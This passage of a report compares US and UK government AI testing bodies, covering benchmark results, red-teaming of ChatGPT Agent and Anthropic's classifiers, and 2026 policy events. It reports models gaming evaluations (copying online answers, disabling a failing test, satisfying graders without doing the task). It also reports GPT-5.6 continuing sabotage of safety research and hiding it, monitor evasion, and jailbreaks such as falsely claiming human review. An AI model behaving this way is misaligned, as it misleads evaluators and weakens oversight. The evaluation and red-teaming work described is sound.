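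The top scores were further from the maximum on ExploitBench, a new hacking test. It gives a model a flawed version of V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has to build the most powerful attack it can, and earns a point for each of 16 stages, from triggering a crash to running its own code. GLM-5.2, which had matched a February model in hacking, earned 21.4% of the available points across 41 flaws, far behind GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at 57.2%.

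In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The centre's hacking result implies a shorter gap of about four months, but for a different model and on a different index.

The safeguards results were mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a great improvement on the DeepSeek models of 2025. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. The centre measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so these results can't show how much the model would help someone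 make a weapon.

The centre tested the American models' safeguards with the developers' extra filters switched on, as customers get them, and GLM-5.2 without any, as a user would run it at home. This is a fair comparison of what people can obtain, but less so of the models themselves. Anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can also remove its tendency to refuse requests.

### In-house work and borrowed parts

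The centre did the hardest parts of these evaluations itself. Its staff wrote PortBench, the hijacking test and the sets of malicious requests. They also built an automated system that searches for new hijacking attacks suited to each model. The centre ran the Chinese models on cloud servers it controlled, which takes some skill with models this large. To check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly, it first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores.

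Outside organisations supplied other parts of the tests. Universities and federal agencies helped to build the private benchmarks for the 2025 DeepSeek report. CTF-Archive uses challenges from an Arizona State University training platform, and Carnegie Mellon researchers wrote ExploitBench. OpenAI developed FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified, which is slightly awkward because the tests compare OpenAI's models with Chinese ones. The agents ran on Inspect, the UK institute's free software.

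The centre also limited how much each agent could read and write. For PortBench and CTF-Archive, the limit was one million "weighted" tokens, which count output in full but text that the model rereads at only 2%. An agent that mostly rereads its own notes could therefore use tens of millions of ordinary tokens, so it is hard to tell whether the limit was low compared with the UK institute's. If it was, the centre's hacking scores are lower bounds on what the models can do, and they probably understate the newest models' abilities most, since those models gained most from higher limits in the UK institute's tests.

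### How agents cheat

In December 2025, NIST published an account of models cheating in the centre's evaluations, written by centre staff Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. In "solution contamination", a model finds information that gives the answer away, and in "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the intended task.

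The model's intentions don't matter under this definition. As CAISI's *Background* to the findings argues, a score earned through a loophole misleads the evaluator whether or not the model could have known the loophole was off limits. It also disadvantages models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

To find cases, the centre built a tool that uses a language model to search the records of past tests. People then checked each apparent success, and the centre improved the tool as they went. CAISI described what they found:

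- GPT-5 searched the internet for solutions to Cybench challenges and copied the answer in three cases. OpenAI's older o3 did so once.
- o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software it was meant to repair and read how somebody else had fixed the bug.
- o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench tasks with changes that would not have worked as real repairs. In one case, it simply disabled the check that was failing.
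- GPT-4o had to use a specific flaw to freeze a server. It flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program accepted this.

Cheating had little effect on most scores. Successful cheating affected 0.3% of the records for Cybench and about the same share for SWE-bench Verified. For o4-mini alone, it affected five of 498 tasks, or about one percentage point. These figures are minimums because the tool may have missed some cases.

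On CVE-Bench, where models attack known software flaws, the share was at least 4.8% on average, though it varied between models. The centre's version had only 15 tasks, so each was worth almost seven points, and several models, including Opus 4, had found loopholes in the same tasks. In the later Kimi report, Opus 4 led Kimi K2 Thinking by 16 points on CVE-Bench. If Opus 4's score includes the affected runs, loopholes in two or three tasks could explain much of that lead. They would not explain GPT-5's lead of more than 33 points on Cybench.

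Failed attempts were far more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. The problem is therefore likely to grow as models get better at finding loopholes.

The centre advised other evaluators to read their records, close loopholes and state the rules clearly in each task. The advice was about accurate scores, not public safety, but it would also have been useful to the UK institute, whose incident happened almost eight months later.

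The centre's staff have also published a list of open questions in measuring AI systems and a post on the CAISI research blog about red-teaming competitions, in which participants try to find new attacks.

### Which tests the centre publishes

The centre has published seven evaluation reports on particular models since 2024, including three with the UK institute.

| Published | Models tested | Availability when tested | Tested with the UK? | Estimated lag |
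|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (two reports) | American models | Before release | Yes | Not applicable |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Open-weight | No | None given |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | No | None given |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | No | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | No | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
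| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Online, before the planned release of its weights | Yes | None given |

Four of the seven reports cover open-weight models after release. Two cover American models before release, and NIST lists both as joint work with the UK institute. The seventh, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers a Chinese model that was already in use but whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The centre has published no report devoted to an unreleased American model since Lutnick renamed it in June 2025.

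The need for permission explains part of this pattern. The centre downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it without using Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not refuse, set conditions or ask to see the results first. The centre can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees, and it may learn things in confidence that it cannot publish.

The centre's instructions are probably a bigger reason. Its tasks under the Action Plan specifically included publishing evaluations of Chinese models, and its remit includes looking for weaknesses in "adversary" systems. Even without any objection from American companies, it would have had a stronger political reason to publish on DeepSeek than on OpenAI.

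The reports on Chinese models also contain results for American ones, so the separation is not complete. For the GLM-5.2 report, the centre tested the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. It therefore needed cooperation from American companies to make the best comparison, although it could test the Chinese model without permission.

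In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote that the reports on DeepSeek's security flaws helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe products, and asked the administration to let the centre keep publishing where possible. He did not name a business that had changed its plans because of a report, so his letter is better evidence of political support than of practical effect.

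### The unpublished tests

ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Its public reports until then covered five Chinese models and two American ones. NIST has not said what it counts as an evaluation. If the seven American models used for comparison in the reports on Chinese models also count, 14 evaluations have public results and roughly two-thirds of the total still have none.

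The testing seems to have continued after the June order. Two anonymous sources familiar with the centre's role told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research. The GLM-5.2 report partly supports them, since it shows the centre still had scores from American models with reduced safeguards. Transformer also reported that the centre had apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted it.

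Judging by the published work, the centre's private hacking tests are probably competent, because the same small team can use the same tools and has experience of finding its own mistakes. The published work is much weaker evidence about the biology and chemistry tests. The centre has not published a measurement of how much a leading model could help someone make a weapon, and a team that is good at testing software may not be good at testing laboratory advice.

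The effect of the private work is even harder to judge. Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. The centre may have reported its findings in confidence or through classified channels, or the companies may have fixed problems without crediting it. But the UK institute also keeps much of its work with developers confidential, and the companies still named it. The missing credit is some evidence that the US tests influenced those releases less, but only weak evidence of how good the tests were.

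## Tests of the same models by both bodies

The two bodies mostly publish work on different models, so they are hard to compare. The few cases where both examined the same model are more useful, because any difference in results must come from the testers, their access, their instructions or chance. The best documented are two tests from late 2024, before either body changed its name. For later models, most of the evidence comes from the developers, who decide what to say about their testers.

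### The agreement to share tests

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together, explore exchanging staff, and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. This published summary lists only what the two sides "intend" to do, so neither can insist on a result from the other.

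The institutes also intended to share information, as far as national laws and contracts allowed. Contracts are an important limit because developers supply models under their own agreements. The memorandum does not entitle the US institute to see what a company gives the UK institute in confidence.

The institutes soon went beyond the one test they had promised and tested two models that were not yet available to the public. They kept working together through the changes of name and government, and in July 2026 they published their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

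### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Both institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. The word "joint" somewhat overstates their collaboration, and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put it in quotation marks. According to the technical report on the Claude model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings.

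The institutes said they had access for a "limited period" but did not give the number of days. They first tried their tests on a separate set of practice tasks, checked the results for faults, and corrected the prompts and software before running the full set. This took longer with o1 because the early version had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes had to make further repairs and run everything again. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The UK institute added that it had not had time to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

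The US institute relied mainly on public benchmarks. It used Cybench's 40 hacking challenges, LAB-Bench's practical biology questions, and MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve another AI model. The UK institute used 47 hacking challenges, including 32 private ones written by its staff and outside experts. Its software and reasoning tests were also private. Testers can design a private task around a particular kind of misuse.

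NIST's official summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, give the main scores. The figures in brackets are for the best of the comparison models the institutes tested.

| Model and subject | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, hacking | 32.5% of all challenges (35%) | 36% of apprentice-level challenges (29%) |
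| o1, hacking | 45% of all challenges (35%) | 36% of apprentice-level challenges (46%) |
| Claude, software and AI development | 57% of the best human improvement to an AI model (48%) | 66% of software tasks (64%) and 47% of reasoning tasks (35%) |
| o1, software and AI development | 48% of the best human improvement to an AI model (49%) | 50% of software tasks (67%) and 57% of reasoning tasks (58%) |

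In the hacking tests, the upgraded Claude was slightly behind its best rival on the American tests and ahead on the British ones, while o1 was well ahead on the American tests and behind on the British ones. The two institutes' December figures support different conclusions about which company's model was better at hacking.

Much of this is probably noise. Each Cybench challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the upgraded Claude was one challenge behind. The UK institute had only 13 apprentice-level tasks for o1, each worth almost eight points, and it described o1 as within the margin of error of the best models. (The overview of the technical report gives o1 46% on these tasks, but the results section and NIST's summary both give 36%.) Claude's scores also changed between the two reports, from 36% to 46% on the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks and from 32.5% to 35% on Cybench. The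 second scores are for the released version of the model, and the institutes may also have improved the software around it.

On Cybench, o1 led because it solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. Cryptography was not one of the nine skill areas in the UK institute's scheme. Competent testers can therefore rank the same models differently because they chose different tasks, which is a good reason to have more than one tester.

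### Biology and safeguards

Only the US institute published biology results. The upgraded Claude did worse than human experts on most LAB-Bench topics. But when the institute gave it software for working with DNA and protein sequences, it did better than the experts on questions about those sequences. The questions were public, but the institute was running its own pilot of adding these tools. A test without them would have understated what a well-equipped user could get from the model.

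For o1, experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security also helped the US institute with biology. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the hacking tests and judged how difficult and realistic the tasks were. The UK institute withheld its biology findings for both models.

The institutes came closest to repeating each other's work when they tested Claude's safeguards. Both used harmful requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public collection, and both tried a jailbreak that the UK institute had developed against the previous Claude. The UK institute counted the attack as successful if the answer gave relevant help, and it succeeded 77.8% of the time on a single try and on 97.8% of the requests within five tries. The US institute scored the answers for helpfulness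 from 1 to 5, and at least half got a 4 or 5. Despite the different scales, both institutes found that the old attack still worked on the new model. Neither reported on o1's safeguards, and the version of o1 they had lacked some of the protections planned for release.

The US institute reported results for four jailbreaks. The UK institute had developed one of them and modified another. The memorandum was presumably meant to encourage this kind of sharing. The UK institute also used its own private set of requests for help with crimes, written in consultation with the Home Office, and its own simple attack on agents, which raised the share of harmful tasks Claude agreed to do from 12.9% to 84.4%.

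The institutes gave their findings to the developers before each model's release. They published the Claude results on 19 November, four weeks after the model came out, and the o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after its release. Each institute posted the same summary on its own website, with a joint technical report for each model. They warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether either model was safe or fit to release.

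### A model that both could download

The two bodies also tested GLM-5.2 separately in 2026. They used different hacking tasks, and both found it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6.

This agreement is more impressive than anything in the 2024 reports, because neither body needed a developer's permission and each could take as long as it liked. The US centre reached the same main conclusion on hacking with much less money. The UK institute had more people and tests, so it could also measure the model on simulated networks. Those results suggested that the model was further behind on long attacks than the shorter tasks had implied.

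### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of working with both governments. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI, the US centre, with finding two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf.

The centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent and attacked the released version in July. It found two flaws, partly by using ChatGPT Agent itself, but at first thought they were useless because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, and the combination got past those protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on any website where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within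 one business day.

From May, the UK institute looked instead for universal jailbreaks against the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again.

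The institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned the filters, and others mistakes in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out unchecked. By the end, the institute thought OpenAI had substantially strengthened the safeguards. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned first.

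The US centre was looking for ways to take control of a software product, while the UK institute spent at least three months, with a lot of inside information, looking for ways to get dangerous advice out of a model. The number of American vulnerabilities (two) is therefore not comparable with the number of British reports (a dozen or more). The American attack was technically ambitious, and it shows that the centre could find serious flaws that a leading developer had missed.

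Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is less helpful for distinguishing the two bodies. Both tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that guard its models against jailbreaks, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave both bodies models with protection ranging from none to full, and let them see the classifiers' scores during testing.

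Anthropic credited the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which government. The red-teamers found, for instance, that falsely claiming a human had reviewed the material could get it past the filters. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to another of their jailbreaks, because a patch would have dealt with only one version of the problem. It is unclear how many of these flaws the US centre found.

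The two bodies did not separate their contributions either. NIST attributed the improvements at both companies to research and evaluations that it said the centre had completed in partnership with the UK institute. UK AISI welcomed the companies' accounts of working with both bodies. The companies had an interest in describing the relationship as productive, but they also admitted to some embarrassing flaws.

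### The system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, so system cards are a more regular source than blog posts. Transformer noted that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable do not credit the American body, and used this to argue that the UK institute "appears to have been more adept" at testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, has four sections on the UK institute's work and none on the US centre's.

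The first section is about hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, completed the simulated attack called The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute had reported three of ten for GPT-5.5 in its own May report. On Doing Life, a cyber range with more security measures, Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished.

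The second is about whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. The institute found no confirmed case of sabotage when the model started from scratch. When researchers placed it in a situation where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, and usually hid this from the user. The model also tried to cheat in 12% of the hacking tests. In one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI published this more than two weeks before the more serious incident of late July began.

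For the third section, the institute studied how easily a monitor could catch the model misbehaving. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning remained effective, while those that saw only its actions were much less reliable.

Only the fourth section, on safeguards, is about vulnerabilities in the usual sense. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, even though OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on its own automated search. Some of the jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as developing an exploit. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks it had received before launch, but the institute expected to find similar ones.

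The picture changes if earlier cards are included.

| System card | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Joint testing before release | Joint testing before release |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Its own section on hacking ability | Its own section on hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Several vulnerabilities, according to Transformer | No vulnerabilities, according to Transformer |
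| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Sections on hacking, sabotage, monitoring and safeguards, with universal jailbreaks | No section |

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* names both institutes in connection with the joint test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card has a section for each body, and it came out less than three months before the card that omitted the US centre. The US centre was therefore doing work that OpenAI thought worth reporting as late as April 2026. Transformer's finding covers two cards from one summer and should not be extended to the centre's whole history.

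### Other reasons for a missing credit

Developers choose what goes into a system card. OpenAI described the safeguards part of the GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal report that contained details unsuitable for publication. Findings from the US centre or the UK institute may be in that internal report. The institute tests models for biological risks, but the only outside evaluation of biology in the card is by SecureBio.

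A classified finding could not appear in a card at all, and the centre's 2026 agreements allow classified testing.

The dates also fit a political explanation. The GPT-5.5 card, with its American section, came out before June, when the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and the GPT-5.6 card came out after. OpenAI may have decided, or been told, to leave out results that the centre could no longer publish. There is no direct evidence of this, and two cards are weak evidence of a pattern. If the explanation is right, the omission does not imply that the centre's testers became worse between April and July.

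Timing may explain the Anthropic case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Transformer reported that the centre seemed to have tested the model days before the government took it offline. If the testing took place after the launch, the results came too late for the original card.

Access is probably the most important of these explanations, because a tester with inside information will find more. For GPT-5.6, the UK institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and watch the filters classify each message in real time. If the US centre had only the model, or had it for only a few days, the centre's lack of universal jailbreaks would show little about its skill.

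A lack of access can also count against the UK institute. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release that September. The institute could not have earned credit for a pre-release test of that model, however good its staff were.

A count of vulnerabilities also leaves out much of what testers do. Measuring a model's hacking ability, for example, produces a score rather than a list of vulnerabilities, and a low score may be the most useful thing a government can learn. The centre has specialised in such measurements, at least in public, while the UK institute has a dedicated red team.

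### What the comparison supports

With these corrections, the system cards no longer support the claim that the US centre was bad at finding vulnerabilities. Its attack on ChatGPT Agent is strong evidence that it could find them. The range of the UK institute's work on GPT-5.6 is stronger evidence in the institute's favour. For that one release, it measured hacking ability, looked for sabotage, tested monitoring methods and broke the safeguards several times. The US centre also covered four areas when it tested the upgraded Claude in 2024, but it has published no report devoted to an unreleased American model since it was renamed in 2025. Confidential work could narrow the gap, but a centre with funds for a few dozen people would struggle to do all of this for every major model.

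The joint tests of 2024 are older but fairer, since both institutes had early access to the same models and the developers did not choose which results to publish. The US institute mostly adapted tests that others had written and used British jailbreaks for part of its safeguards work. The UK institute mostly used tests it had written itself. The US centre has since built private tests such as PortBench, so it may have relied on public benchmarks in 2024 more because it was new than because of how it was designed. The UK institute was only months older, though, having started as a taskforce with £100 million.

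## What happened when governments intervened

Published tests mostly show what the two bodies could do under normal conditions. From June 2025, politicians repeatedly changed those conditions at short notice. Each decision is a natural experiment that allows a before-and-after comparison, but the comparisons are rough because each decision happened once and several overlapped. All the decisions in the table came from Washington, including the one that affected the British institute.

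| Date | Decision | Part of capacity it affected most | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | New name and mission for the US centre | Choice of what to test | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| April 2026 | Removal of the centre's director after four days | Staff | Testing and new agreements with developers |
| May 2026 | Deletion of web pages about three testing agreements | Publication, slightly | Apparently the agreements themselves |
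| June 2026 | Instruction to stop publishing model reports | Publication | Internal testing, and two reports on Chinese models |
| September 2026 | Request to withhold new American models from the UK institute | Access | Staff, tools and publication |

### A new name and a dismissed director

The centre's core work stayed largely the same after its name changed in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, although Howard Lutnick had presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the centre lost some freedom to choose which models to evaluate. A month after the name change, the AI Action Plan required it to evaluate Chinese models, which were the subject of its next three public evaluations.

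The administration also cut NIST's workforce in 2025. It is unclear how many of the people who left had tested AI models, so the effect on the centre is hard to judge. The centre could evidently still test models, because that September it published its first evaluation done separately from the UK institute.

Collin Burns was removed as the centre's director in April 2026. He had moved across the country and given up his shares in Anthropic to take the job. Tom's Hardware cited a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

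Testing continued under Burns's replacement, Chris Fall. In the first week of May, the centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Staff had probably done most of this work before Burns arrived, so it shows only that a few chaotic days in the centre's leadership did not stop the work.

The damage to leadership and recruitment may last longer. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Most people with experience of testing frontier models have worked for one of a few companies. Ian Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares and still chairs the UK institute, whereas Burns gave up his and lost the US job anyway. That difference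 will presumably make people from Anthropic warier of taking senior posts at the US centre.

Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements seem to have survived, because Google said in July that it had let the government see a new model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. This is weak evidence, since Google's statement referred to the government and not to the centre in particular.

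### The instruction to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The order gave the main technical job to other agencies. According to Senator Budd's letter to the White House, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and decide which models were advanced enough to count. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd's summary mentions no role for the centre,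 although it had been measuring hacking abilities for almost two years.

A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo, summarising the story, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials behind the instruction. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order had assigned the centre's existing work to a new group.

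The concern about misuse is a good reason to withhold some findings, but a weaker one for stopping all reports, since the centre's earlier reports were mainly scores and comparisons that would not help an attacker much. Officials could instead have reviewed each report for dangerous details.

Budd wrote his letter on 26 June, and his office published it four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the effort to protect critical infrastructure, did not object to the NSA's new role, and wanted the NSA and the centre to work together. He argued that the centre should publish its findings because they help researchers outside government, including those who build tests.

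The instruction did not stop every report. The centre finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 no earlier than 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute also came out in July.

Nobody has published the instruction, so its scope can only be inferred. It evidently did not cover every result for American models, because the GLM-5.2 report included some. Officials most likely made an exception for reports about Chinese models, which the Action Plan had required the centre to publish. Budd had praised those reports in particular, though there is no evidence that his letter led to an exception. Officials may instead have approved the two July reports individually, or the rule may have become stricter later.

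Since July, the centre has published no evaluation from which the public could learn what a particular model can do. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to the AP story. AP reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is a little too broad, because NIST has continued to issue draft guidance and Scale released the chemistry benchmark from its partnership with the centre in October.

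The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but later evidence supports its story. A senator from the president's party treated it as credible enough to write to the officials involved, and the centre's model reports stopped after July.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within days, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the department acted because it was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. By 1 July, it had lifted the restrictions on both models (ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models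 after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

The centre was well placed to advise on this. It is part of the Commerce Department and had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer described the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the investor David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Afterwards, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, while Bessent and Wiles pressed the department to reopen access. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome.

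The centre also had a secondary role when the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The request to limit the release came from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called it the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, giving the model only to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the company also objected publicly, saying such a process should not become "the long-term default". The general release followed on 9 July.

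Test results may have mattered more than these accounts suggest, since journalists' sources tend to know more about who argued with whom than about what was in a technical briefing. The day before the request became public, Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The centre may well have been one of them.

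These episodes change the meaning of "voluntary" in the United States. Developers have no legal duty to give the centre their models, yet the government took two models off the market within days and held back a third for about two weeks. A company that expects this kind of treatment has a strong reason to cooperate with whichever office will make the decision, and in June that office was not the centre. Influence over releases is not one of the five parts of testing capacity, however, and the UK institute has no power to block a model either.

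### The secret testing framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing system. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies went to Washington to review a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the draft. Only companies that might take part would see the details.

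Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. National security could justify keeping the test questions secret, but it seems a weaker reason for not telling the public which models qualify, who tests them and what happens if one does badly.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell whether the centre gained or lost influence. Transformer had reported in July that the centre would supposedly play a "crucial" part in the new system. If so, the classified process may have given its staff more information and influence, even though they published less. But if the NSA took over most of the testing, the centre may have lost work as well as its public role.

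### Reporting to the White House

In August, the Commerce Department cut a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, as Wang (2026) revealed in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The change followed a dispute about the Census Bureau, another part of the department, and there is no evidence that anyone used it to alter the centre's findings. But it removed a rule that the centre's staff might have cited against any attempt to do so.

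AP then reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff might change or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. After the events of June, a centre that White House officials listen to might be more useful than one they ignore, even if it is less independent.

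The evidence for the new arrangement is thin. AP's account rests on two former officials who remained anonymous to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the same story, so it does not independently confirm AP's account. The public evidence is stronger for the centre's lack of a permanent director and its missing reports.

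### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The government put a new task force in charge, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

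At its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The centre works on at least the first two, but the task force gave the report to the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, an outside advisory group. It might still ask the centre for help.

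The companies met the task force again on 3 December and agreed to some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out the commitments:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

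The published commitments give the US centre no role. The companies hire the auditors, and the auditors' work has no deadline. In its account of the White House statement, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* doesn't mention the centre either. AP reported that, as of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord.

The accord is also separate from the centre's testing agreements. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the centre but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have no announced testing agreement. The auditors could use the centre's methods, or the government could ask the centre to check the auditors' work, but nobody has announced either plan. For now, the accord may increase outside testing without increasing the government's capacity to test. An auditor paid by a developer is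 also less independent of that developer than a government laboratory is.

### The White House request to withhold models

The UK institute's difficulties became widely known on 24 September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the national cyber director's office, which had also been involved in the publication halt and the GPT-5.6 delay. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners, and that it had the right to go first "because they're American companies".

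Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. This confirmation makes the request one of the better-supported events in this history, although neither company commented. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) and other articles mostly repeated Politico's account.

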